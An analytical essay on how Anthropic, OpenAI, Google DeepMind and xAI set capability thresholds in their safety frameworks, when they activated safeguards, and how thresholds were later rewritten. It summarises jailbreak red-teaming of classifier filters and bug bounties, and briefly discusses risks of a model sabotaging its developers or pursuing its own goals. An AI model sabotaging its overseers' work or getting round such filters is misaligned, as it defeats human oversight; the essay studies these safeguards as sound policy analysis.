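- access rules that vary with how far Anthropic trusts the customer
- classifiers that check requests and answers as they appear
- slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards
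- a procedure for finding new jailbreaks and patching them quickly

Many of the planned security measures were already in place. Anthropic labelled the whole description non-binding.

A research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), followed in January 2025. The researchers trained filters on examples that a language model had generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with prizes of up to $15,000. The attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but none got the system to answer all ten test questions about weapons in even half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

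The prototype refused far too many requests to be ready for customers. The team then built a more practical version, which stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. This evidence that a strong filter was practical became public four months before the activation and 16 months after Anthropic published the requirement.

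Anthropic tested the system again in 2025. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and described several months of work on stress-testing the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic still wrote that some future models might need these safeguards. It activated them that May because it was uncertain what its new model could do.

Seen from October 2024, this sequence fits the critics' account well. Anthropic rewrote the threshold and the required safeguards while its teams were building those safeguards, and it published the requirement and the plan on the same day. The people drafting the standard could have based it on the work in progress. In version 2.0, Anthropic required layered defences, monitoring, fast repair of weaknesses and special terms for trusted users, and each of these has a counterpart in the plan. The activation came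 only seven months after version 2.0.

But most of the overlap between the 2024 requirement and the October 2024 plan dates back to 2023. Version 1.0 already required automated detection of misuse, prompt fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks, testing by experts, and a separate tier of access for vetted users. The plan seems to be an attempt to build what was on that list. If so, version 2.0 took its safeguards from work based on version 1.0, and the overlap is weak evidence that Anthropic wrote the rule to suit itself.

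The 2023 version required, in general terms, strong protection against misuse and against theft by anyone short of a state. The 2024 version set the standard by which Anthropic would later judge itself. It added the threshold's wording about people with basic technical training, which version 2.2 kept, and a new test for the filters, which was whether realistic attackers would be "highly unlikely" to get seriously useful help "consistently". Such wording can determine whether a nearly finished safeguard passes, and Anthropic chose it when it had a good idea of what safeguards it would have. It adjusted a footnote to the security standard as late as May 2025. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that the requirement for strong safeguards came before the main work on misuse, but not that the standard for meeting it did.

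Version 2.0 also gives Anthropic's estimate that the ASL-3 security standard would require roughly 5–10% of its employees. If about that share already worked on security in September 2023, Anthropic needed few new staff to meet the standard, but if the share was 2%, it had to move many people into security. Staffing figures from that time could help settle whether Anthropic set the security requirement where it already planned to act, and would reveal more than further debate over the wording.

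### Karnofsky's account and the missing upper levels

Karnofsky writes that the designers based their goals on abstract views about which protections would make risk low for a given threat, rather than on what was both ambitious and achievable. He helped to promote this approach in 2023, while working with METR, because he thought some protections that looked out of reach might turn out to be possible. Others, such as securing model weights against the most capable states if powerful AI came soon, probably were out of reach, but he thought it worth starting from a consensus that they were desirable. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious design had he known how hard the policies would be to change.

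If Karnofsky is right, the critics are wrong about how the thresholds began. A company that bases its targets on threat models will sometimes find that it has promised the impossible, which is roughly what he says happened. He thinks the goal for jailbreaks is achievable, though he says this became clear only later. He thinks Anthropic was far from being able to meet the goals for its higher thresholds.

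Karnofsky's account is better evidence of what the outside designers proposed than of how Anthropic's staff chose among the proposals. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, as METR was then called, for substantial advice on the first version of its policy, so Karnofsky knew the ideas that went into it. But he began advising Anthropic on the policy only about a year after its adoption, and joined full-time in January 2025. He also led the later rewrite, which is easier to justify if the old goals were set without regard to practicality.

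One of his reasons is compatible with the critics' view. He assumed that companies knew better than he did what was achievable and would push back on anything that wasn't. If Anthropic did push back, feasibility still helped determine which targets survived, only at a later stage. Anthropic's own statements suggest that it considered both risk and practicality. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission on the British government's proposals, describes levels designed to balance targeting catastrophic risk with encouraging useful applications and progress on safety. In version 2.0, the company wrote that it had weighed benefits as well as risks and believed the safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

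In 2023 Anthropic specified ASL-2, which it already met, and ASL-3, which it was preparing to meet. It left ASL-4 for later, promising to define the tests for it before training any ASL-3 model. This is the most awkward fact for the view that developers chose thresholds purely from threat models. In January 2025, Pistillo's *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* reported that Anthropic was still working on the thresholds for ASL-4, and that researchers were objecting to policies with undefined upper limits. That March, less than two months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. As Stelling and colleagues noted, it still did not define the security that ASL-4 would require.

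Placement by feasibility would explain this pattern, since a company can write firm rules for work it knows how to do. Honest ignorance would explain it too, because nobody in 2023 had seen a model at ASL-4, and rules written without one could easily have been wrong. What Anthropic did write about the upper levels helps to separate the two explanations. In 2023 it guessed that ASL-4 would need better security than the strongest technology companies had, enough to make theft prohibitively costly for a state even with help from many employees. It expected this to take new research and several years of planning. A year later, in version 2.0, it expected that a model able to automate AI research would need protection against states.

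A company limiting itself to what it could deliver would be unlikely to have written those sentences. But they were guesses and expectations, which Anthropic could drop without breaking a rule. The explanation that best fits both the documents and Karnofsky's account is that Anthropic based its ambitions on threat models, but turned an ambition into a detailed requirement only once it could see how to meet it. I am moderately confident in this, because a few internal memos from the summer of 2023 could prove it wrong.

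Anthropic's choice of safety margin also supports the view that practicality did not decide everything. In 2023 the company promised that its tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous, with room for a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. In October 2024 it admitted that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. If staff had first checked what they could measure, they would not have chosen a sixfold margin.

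### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, when, as Pistillo notes, GPT-4 was its latest public model. That version already included the High threshold for biology, worded in terms of "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase that critics thought reasonable people could interpret differently. OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. In June it published *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, in which it said it expected coming models to reach High and described the safeguards it was putting in place for them. In July it applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, again without having established that the model had reached the threshold.

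OpenAI's activation came 19 months after its first framework, and Anthropic's came 20 months after its own. The intervals are probably similar because the two companies' models were improving at a similar pace, so they are weak evidence of either company's plans. The interval between OpenAI's April rewrite and its July launch is more useful, because safeguards for a product that launches in July are normally well advanced by April. OpenAI very likely knew which safeguards it would have when it wrote the version it then applied. The April text is therefore poor evidence that the threshold came before the safeguards, as is version 2.0 for Anthropic.

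The December 2023 text is a better candidate, because it came a year and a half before the biology post. But the post shows only the latest date the work could have started. OpenAI may have begun much earlier without announcing it, either before or after it wrote the framework.

OpenAI's requirements are also harder to compare with a plan, since they mostly state aims. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI their highest mark, 75%, for describing what protection against misuse should achieve: a model that resists jailbreaks, monitoring that catches harmful use, and access that depends on trust. They gave it the lowest mark, 10%, for security, because it declined to state what would be sufficient. If a standard doesn't define "sufficient", company leaders largely set the requirement when they review a finished safeguard and decide whether it is good enough.

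Google DeepMind attached no particular safeguards to its capability levels in May 2024, so it had no requirement that could have matched or departed from its plans. In the February 2025 version, it recommended security levels from RAND's scale. Stelling and colleagues credit it with reasons that seem to come from threat models, for example that thieves could use a stolen model to develop still more dangerous ones. For biological and chemical weapons, though, it recommended only level 2 of five. A company with Google's security staff may well have met that level already, in which case this recommendation called for no improvement, however good the threat model behind it. Checking this would require knowing how Google rated its own security on RAND's scale in early 2025.

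It is even harder to establish when the protections against misuse originated. Google DeepMind can wait until late to choose its measures, so its framework contains no earlier specification to compare with what the company eventually built.

### xAI and limits written as numbers

Numerical limits should make it easier to detect whether a developer set its thresholds according to how its models currently perform. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is an interesting case because it uses numbers more freely than most developers. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI sets its misuse threshold at more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. On paper, both figures are far stricter than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. xAI also published five steps by which someone might use AI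 to make a biological or chemical weapon, the most detailed account in any of the twelve frameworks.

But these numbers describe the harm done by an attack, and a developer can't measure a death toll by testing a model. They also have no probability attached. Grok has no score to compare with them, so they can't be used to show that xAI set its threshold at Grok's existing level of capability.

An acceptance criterion is different because it limits a test score. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous requests. If its current model answers 1 in 100, that model already passes, and the next could be four times worse and still pass. If the current model answers 1 in 5, the developer has to improve on it to meet the same limit. The limit alone doesn't show how much improvement it requires, so we need Grok's scores on the same tests at the time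 to tell whether xAI set its acceptance criteria at levels Grok already met.

Stelling and colleagues did not run such tests. Their marks do suggest that numerical limits on safeguards were rare and weak across the industry, since no developer scored above 10% for stating how often its protections against misuse may fail. xAI received 5% for its treatment of risks overall, the lowest of the twelve developers. But a low mark for a missing or loose limit means that the researchers thought the framework required too little, and doesn't show that xAI copied the limit from its own results.

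A developer can also set a numerical threshold well beyond what its models can currently do. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself includes making an advance like the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. A model could have met this criterion when OpenAI wrote it only if the company's research had already become five times faster.

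### The sequence in dates

The table lists the original thresholds separately from the rewritten ones because the rewritten ones came much closer in time to the activations. A public sign of work on a safeguard shows only that the work had begun by that date, and it may have started earlier.

| Threshold | Date set | First public sign of the safeguard work | Date activated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3, version 1.0 | September 2023 | September 2023 for security; August 2024 for the stronger misuse filters | May 2025 |
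| Anthropic, ASL-3 as reworded in version 2.0 | October 2024 | Before the rewording, as above | May 2025 |
| OpenAI, High in biology, first framework | December 2023 | June 2025 at the latest | July 2025 |
| OpenAI, High in biology, version 2 | April 2025 | June 2025 at the latest | July 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, critical levels for biology | May 2024, with recommended security levels by February 2025 | No safeguards specified in 2024 to compare | No single date, since protections normally come before the level |

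## Activating safeguards without a confirmed threshold crossing

None of the activation dates in that table marks a confirmed crossing. Anthropic described its decision on Claude Opus 4 as precautionary, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. In a precautionary activation, a developer applies a threshold's safeguards to a model without having established that the model crossed the threshold. This may protect the public when nobody can measure the danger well, but it may also let the developer choose the activation date.

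### Required and voluntary precaution

A framework can require or allow a developer to act when it is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic referred to both kinds of provision when it announced the ASL-3 activation. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold or that Anthropic had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one. It also allowed Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards than it was sure were necessary.

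If a bridge has a ten-tonne limit and drivers must prove their lorries are under it before they cross, a driver with an unweighed lorry has to take the detour. If police stop only lorries they know are too heavy, a careful driver may still take the detour, but he can choose a day when it suits him.

If a developer is required to activate safeguards once it can no longer show that a model is safe, the threshold is lower in practice, because that point may come long before anyone could show that the model is dangerous. Outsiders can also check the developer's conduct by asking for its evidence of safety. If precaution is voluntary, the developer can wait for the next model without breaking a rule, so it can finish its safeguards before announcing that it has activated them. The threshold may still be the reason it built the safeguards, but the activation date is poor evidence of that.

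Anthropic's documents don't make clear whether its policy required the ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 or only allowed them. In the announcement, Anthropic described activating them as a decision the policy allowed. But it also wrote that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, which would have made the safeguards compulsory under its own rule about doubt. Anthropic probably used "required" to mean that the model had actually crossed the threshold, and saw the activation as an interim measure while testing continued. Much then depends on how Anthropic's staff interpret the phrase "sufficiently far below".

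OpenAI's activations look voluntary. Its Preparedness Framework has no rule requiring the Safety Advisory Group to count an unresolved case as a crossing, so OpenAI was using its own discretion when it treated such a case as High.

### How Anthropic decided on Claude Opus 4

The decision goes back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic kept that model at ASL-2 only after complicated first test results and several rounds of argument between the team that ran the tests and a second team whose job was to criticise its findings. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* says there was a "substantial probability" that Anthropic's next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and that the company had already made significant progress towards having them ready.

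After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons. The company wanted the protections running before the policy might require them, and it expected to need practice in improving them.

Anthropic then tested Opus 4 together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. In the most direct test of whether the models could help with weapons, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models reports the results of this and other tests, along with the cutoffs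 Anthropic had set for interpreting them.

| Test | Anthropic's lines | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons planning, score relative to the internet-only group | Acceptable risk up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

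On the planning test, Opus 4 was under the line that Anthropic associated with acceptable risk. Anthropic still judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3, which is reasonable given how small the groups were. The internet-only group averaged 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If it had averaged 22%, the ratio of the Opus 4 group's score to its score would have been about 2.9, which is over the line. Deloitte's experts also found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, and several outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved unlike any model they had tested before. However, every participant in the planning test made at least one mistake that would have ruined the plan.

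These results probably did not trigger the activation. Even if Opus 4 had done no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would still have been Anthropic's next most advanced model, and under the earlier decision it would probably still have launched with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic concluded from the new tests that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections. It had said it might return the model to ASL-2, but the tests gave it no grounds to do so.

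But the earlier decision was a response to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's test results. Anthropic saw that model improving on the tests, forecast that the next would be near the threshold, and committed to using the safeguards before it had the next model's scores. This is how the designers of if-then commitments wanted developers to behave. A critic can reply that the safeguards were already nearly finished when Anthropic committed to using them.

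The safeguards were ready by May, at least by the standard Anthropic applied. The policy called for protections "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this as identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone make a weapon and significantly obstructing them. Before the launch, it had tested the new filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a bug bounty. It had also added more than 100 security controls.

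Some of these safeguards met the standard only narrowly. The filters at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's secure systems were preliminary. Security staff made up 5.2% of employees, just inside Anthropic's 5–10% estimate, and that figure includes "security-adjacent" roles. Anthropic had also narrowed a footnote in the security standard earlier that month. A developer that could easily meet the security requirement would probably not have landed so near the bottom of its own staffing range, so the requirement may have been demanding. Anthropic may instead have counted roles until it reached 5%, which the published figure can't rule out.

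### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic launched Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 but kept it at the lower level. Test results supported that decision. Sonnet 4's ratio on the planning test was only a little above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.53, and Deloitte's experts found Sonnet 4 about as helpful to an attacker as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The virology results are more awkward for Anthropic. Sonnet 4 scored between 50% and 80% on both tasks, a range in which Anthropic's method calls for further evaluation. Anthropic wrote that the model stayed below the rule-in line, but if doubt alone requires ASL-3, the rule-out line is the one that matters, and Sonnet 4 was above it. Anthropic would answer that it weighed all the tests together, which is a fair way to handle noisy measurements. It also disclosed a weakness in the planning test, whose participants had used an earlier and probably less capable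 version of Sonnet 4. It planned more testing but did not expect the result to change.

Anthropic gave ASL-3 protection to a model under one of its limits for acceptable risk, and withheld it from Sonnet 4, which was over another. Both decisions may have been right, but both rested on staff judgement. Extending the filters to Sonnet 4 would have added computing costs and mistaken refusals to a second product, though nothing Anthropic has published suggests that this influenced the decision. The plan made after Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only the most advanced model, so leaving Sonnet 4 without the protection was also consistent with that plan, and we can't tell from the decision whether the tests or the plan determined the outcome.

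### ChatGPT agent and the model before it

OpenAI also made a public forecast before activating its biology safeguards, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, was slightly more specific in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), where he predicted that some successors of the o3 model would reach High, but gave no date. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent a month later, it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

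The test results don't explain very well why OpenAI drew the line between o3, which it had classified as below High, and the agent:

- On questions about problems in virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. All of them beat the average human expert score of 40%, including GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.
- On errors in published laboratory protocols, the agent had the best score of OpenAI's models but was still below the median expert, at 42%.
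- SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, found the agent roughly level with o3 on tasks that did not depend on searching many sources.

The agent was clearly better than o3 at tasks that depended on searching. It answered four of ten very hard questions that SecureBio chose, all of which require a thorough search of the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to an attacker. Seven experts who each spent a few hours with an unprotected version thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience, but they also found that it made errors that could set a moderately experienced person back by months.

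OpenAI's explanation relies less on any single result. The company wrote that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of gains can take a model over the threshold even if each gain looks minor. This is a good argument against comparing each new model only with the last one, since a developer that did so might never find a crossing. But it gives no reason to choose one model in the series over the one before or after it. OpenAI could have used the same argument to treat o3 as High, or to wait for the model after the agent.

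The state of the safeguards does distinguish o3 from the agent. According to the June post, OpenAI was already running early versions of its biology safeguards on o3, and had used that experience to improve its automated systems and fix problems in how human reviewers handled suspicious conversations. By July, it had tested the safeguards on a live product. If OpenAI had wanted to wait for working safeguards before declaring a model High, July would have been a good time to do it.

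An OpenAI staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such protections. In *Risky Business*, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative praised the classification as the kind of caution other developers should copy. Both may be right, but they are comparing the activation with a launch without safeguards, which OpenAI was unlikely to attempt with the safeguards already running. Neither judgement explains why o3 did not count as High.

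OpenAI applied the same classification to the main reasoning model in GPT-5 the following month, again without definitive evidence, and carried it over to later models.

### Cyberattacks and Google's alerts

OpenAI's activation of cybersecurity safeguards in February 2026 followed the same pattern. OpenAI had judged the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High at release but expected models to cross the threshold soon. It also placed the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High. OpenAI then wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, and activated the safeguards. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was less careful, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

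"Cannot rule out" is a much lower bar than "hits". If OpenAI had applied the lower bar consistently, it would have needed positive evidence that GPT-5.2-Codex was safe before placing that model below High. OpenAI may have had such evidence, but its framework did not require it. The safeguards included automated monitoring and restricting the most advanced capabilities to trusted users, though outsiders later disputed whether OpenAI had met all of its own requirements. Fortune reported that OpenAI also held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March, was the first general-purpose model to get the High cyber safeguards, and OpenAI later designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

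Google DeepMind's framework uses alert thresholds to deal with uncertainty about whether a model has reached a critical level. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. It later reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google had not established that either model was at the critical level. An alert requires a response plan but not the full safeguards. Google therefore has less freedom than OpenAI to ignore a worrying result, but more freedom to decide how to respond than Anthropic's rule for uncertain cases allowed.

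### A safeguard after Anthropic denied a crossing

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, which was for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the most pressing risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic still published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work.

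Anthropic said it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

That promise relied on a routine comparison of two models instead of a judgement about whether a model could automate a junior researcher, and nobody knows exactly what would count as that. Anthropic also made the promise before launching the model it applied to, which left the company less room to choose the date. A sceptic would point out that the safeguard was a document. Writing it took expert time and may have embarrassed the company, but it did not slow the model down, make it refuse legitimate requests or require new security. Developers are likely to find precautions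 easiest to take when they impose so little burden.

In the table of these cases, "None known" means that no published evidence shows a delay. A developer could still have moved a date without telling anyone.

| Developer and model | Date | Threshold | What the developer had established | Were the safeguards ready? | Sign that the launch moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3, weapons | Could not rule out a crossing | Yes, with filters for biology only | None known |
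| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Alert, cyberattacks | Alert reached, critical level not established | An alert requires a plan, not finished safeguards | None known |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High, biology | No definitive evidence of a crossing | Yes, early versions had run on o3 | None known |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert, weapons | Alert reached, critical level not established | As for Gemini 2.5 Pro | None known |
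| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 2025 | High, biology | No definitive evidence of a crossing | Yes, after ChatGPT agent | None known |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | Could not rule out a crossing | In place at launch, adequacy disputed | No delay known, but API access came later |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI R&D-4 | Decided that it had not crossed | The report was the safeguard | None known |

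### The zone of ambiguity

Many activations are precautionary because developers' quick tests are no longer informative. Anthropic calls the resulting gap a "zone of ambiguity". A model enters it when it passes the quick tests and leaves when a stronger test shows that the risk is high.

Human experts average 22.1% on one of Anthropic's tests, a set of virology questions with images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten that score, so by the time of Opus 4 the test could no longer support a finding of safety for any current model. For another test, about unusual problems in biological engineering, Anthropic did not know what score should count as worrying.

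Showing that a model is dangerous takes much better evidence. Participants in the planning test only had to write plans, and a plan that looks good on paper can fail in the laboratory. Laboratory work involves tacit knowledge, such as how a healthy cell culture should look, which people mostly learn by doing. Anthropic reported that most of the experts it surveyed thought this knowledge was important, while some thought others exaggerate how much of a barrier it is. Anthropic's estimates of real danger therefore relied on a probabilistic model whose main inputs were uncertain.

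A strict rule about doubt requires a developer to act when a model enters the zone, while voluntary precaution lets it act at any point in the zone, which by February 2026 had lasted through at least nine months of new models. Even the strict rule leaves some freedom, because the developer chooses the tests. On the virology questions alone, Anthropic would have had to treat Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a doubtful case, as would OpenAI with GPT-4o. Both companies relied on other, harder tests to place those models below the zone.

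### A trial in a real laboratory

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the best evidence so far about hands-on work. They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and had them attempt laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other could use only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did.

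The percentages show no benefit from the models, but they correspond to only about four people in one group and five in the other. By a standard rough calculation, numbers that small are compatible with AI help nearly tripling a novice's chance of success or cutting it by three-quarters. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence about whether they helped a few, and a terrorist group may need only a few.

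This is probably the ambiguous laboratory trial that Anthropic mentioned when it introduced version 3.0 that same month. The subject and date fit, as does Anthropic's complaint about how long such studies take. Anthropic had also mentioned funding longer-term research on laboratory skills in the Opus 4 system card. However, it did not name the trial and could have meant another one, since OpenAI was also investing in laboratory studies of novices in 2025.

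Even if Anthropic had known the result in May 2025, it could not have used it to clear Opus 4, because the study did not rule out a near tripling and so did not establish that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Under a framework like OpenAI's, in which doubt does not require action, the same result would have given Anthropic a defensible reason to stay at ASL-2.

### Caution or control over the date

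Developers may have activated safeguards without a confirmed threshold crossing out of caution, because they could not measure the danger. Or they may have used the uncertainty to choose a convenient time for each activation, after the safeguards worked and before anyone could accuse them of delay. Both explanations could be true, since a cautious company also prefers a convenient date, but they lead to different predictions.

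If caution was the main reason, we would expect developers to activate safeguards once they no longer had enough evidence that a model was safe, even if they weren't ready. An unprepared developer would occasionally have to delay a launch or restrict a product. Models with similar scores should receive similar treatment, and developers should be willing to drop safeguards if later research shows that a model doesn't need them. If control over the date was the main reason, activations should come soon after the first working safeguards, and launches should stay on schedule. The last model below the threshold should also be similar to the first model above it.

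The lack of known delays fits the second explanation, though early preparation would produce the same record. The comparison of ChatGPT agent with o3 is better evidence. OpenAI had two models with similar results on most biology tests and put the threshold between them just after trying out the safeguards on the first. The agent does search better, but OpenAI did not base its decision mainly on that. Control over the date seems the more likely explanation for this activation.

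Opus 4 is some evidence against the idea that developers placed thresholds where they already planned to act. The model scored below Anthropic's published line for acceptable risk, so a company that wanted to avoid the safeguards could have cited that result, kept the model at ASL-2 and saved the cost of the filters. Anthropic instead activated the safeguards because the result was close to the line, as it had planned to do before it saw the scores. The evidence would be stronger if the safeguards had not been nearly finished when Anthropic made that plan.

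Anthropic said that it might lift the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold, but in February 2026 it was still using and improving them. This does not show whether Anthropic had already planned to adopt the protections or was acting out of caution, because by then it had more capable models to protect, and a cautious company would also have kept them.

The most informative case would be a model with inconclusive tests and unfinished safeguards. A developer whose rules require safeguards when in doubt would have to hold the model back. To keep its launch date, it could instead decide that the model was just below the threshold, and outsiders would see an ordinary release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 are the obvious candidates, because their developers classified them as below the threshold but said a crossing was likely soon. No published evidence suggests that either company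 adjusted its judgement to avoid a delay. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the written exchanges between Anthropic's two testing teams would show whether anyone asked if the ASL-3 safeguards were ready before the company decided that it did not need them.

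## Thresholds and requirements rewritten as models approached them

A developer with inconclusive tests and unfinished safeguards can also keep its launch date by rewriting the framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official who runs the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but no one outside the company has to agree to it.

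A developer can loosen a threshold by raising the capability level, so its next model falls short and needs no new safeguard, or by lowering the required safeguard, so its existing protections are enough even if the model crosses the threshold. Suppose a framework says that a model able to do a junior researcher's job must be stored where foreign intelligence services can't steal it, and the company can so far keep out only criminals. The company could launch on time by changing "a junior researcher's job" to "the work of a whole research department", or "foreign intelligence services" to "criminals". It could also leave both phrases alone and withdraw its promise to wait until the safeguard is ready.

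A company has little reason to relax a requirement it was going to meet anyway, so a late relaxation suggests that the original threshold was not set where the company already planned to act, though the revised one may be.

Anthropic has published the most complete record of its revisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog covering all nine versions since 2023. The table lists the changes that most affect what happens when a model reaches a threshold.

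| Version and date | Before | After | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Early signs of self-copying require ASL-3 | The same signs prompt more testing and faster preparation | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later |
| 2.1, March 2025 | One threshold for automating AI research, with protection against states expected | Two thresholds, with ASL-3 security for the lower one | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later |
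| 2.1, March 2025 | Define ASL-4 by the time a model reaches ASL-3 | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards are upgraded | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay until safeguards are adequate | Delay only under stated conditions about competitors | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month |
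| 3.0, February 2026 | Automating an entry-level researcher requires an affirmative case | Threshold removed, leaving only the higher one for AI research | Claude Opus 4.6, earlier that month |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" make novel weapons (a tracker's paraphrase) | Standing in for scarce, world-leading specialists | Claude Mythos 5, two weeks later |
| 3.1 and 3.4, April and July 2026 | Two years of AI progress in one | The same, with overall progress speeding up and likely to speed up further | An unreleased model that finished training in July |

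### The autonomy trigger

Version 2.0 left the self-copying capability level roughly unchanged but removed the safeguard attached to it. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard".

This reason is believable. A human expert could finish each of the sample tasks within a working day, and a model that can do half of them isn't obviously close to causing a catastrophe. Anthropic had also called the tasks placeholders from the start. But in a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its latest tests before changing the rule, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text first. It considered the new tests a stronger measure of the same ability.

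The change could have spared Anthropic a requirement it wasn't ready to meet, since it was still building its ASL-3 filters in October 2024. By May 2025 the company had applied ASL-3 protections to its best model under the biology threshold, so the change could have affected only models launched between those dates and smaller ones such as Sonnet 4.

Version 2.0 also made one rule stricter, and this change probably had more effect than the loss of the trigger. Under version 1.0, Anthropic used tests specified in advance to decide whether a model needed stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 instead required an affirmative case that the model was sufficiently far below each threshold, so doubt about this could be enough to require stronger safeguards. Anthropic activated them for Opus 4 because of this rule.

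Several smaller changes loosened requirements. Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. It replaced the sixfold safety margin with informal estimates. It also stopped requiring ASL-2 security to protect against distillation (training a copycat model on another model's answers), on the grounds that ASL-2 models were not yet dangerous enough for this to matter.

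### The divided threshold and the promise about ASL-4

In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly advance AI research, and expected such models to need protection against state hackers. Version 2.1 split this threshold into AI R&D-4, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5, for one that could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which is not designed to stop state hackers, and an affirmative case addressing the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

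In May 2025, Anthropic argued that the danger at AI R&D-4 comes mostly from a model sabotaging the company from within, so preventing theft does little to reduce it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company, disagreed. He argued that a model just over this threshold could already speed up AI research considerably, because it would be fast, cheap, and better than people at some tasks. If a hostile or less careful developer stole it, he thought, the risk could rise a great deal, so AI R&D-4 should probably require ASL-4 security.

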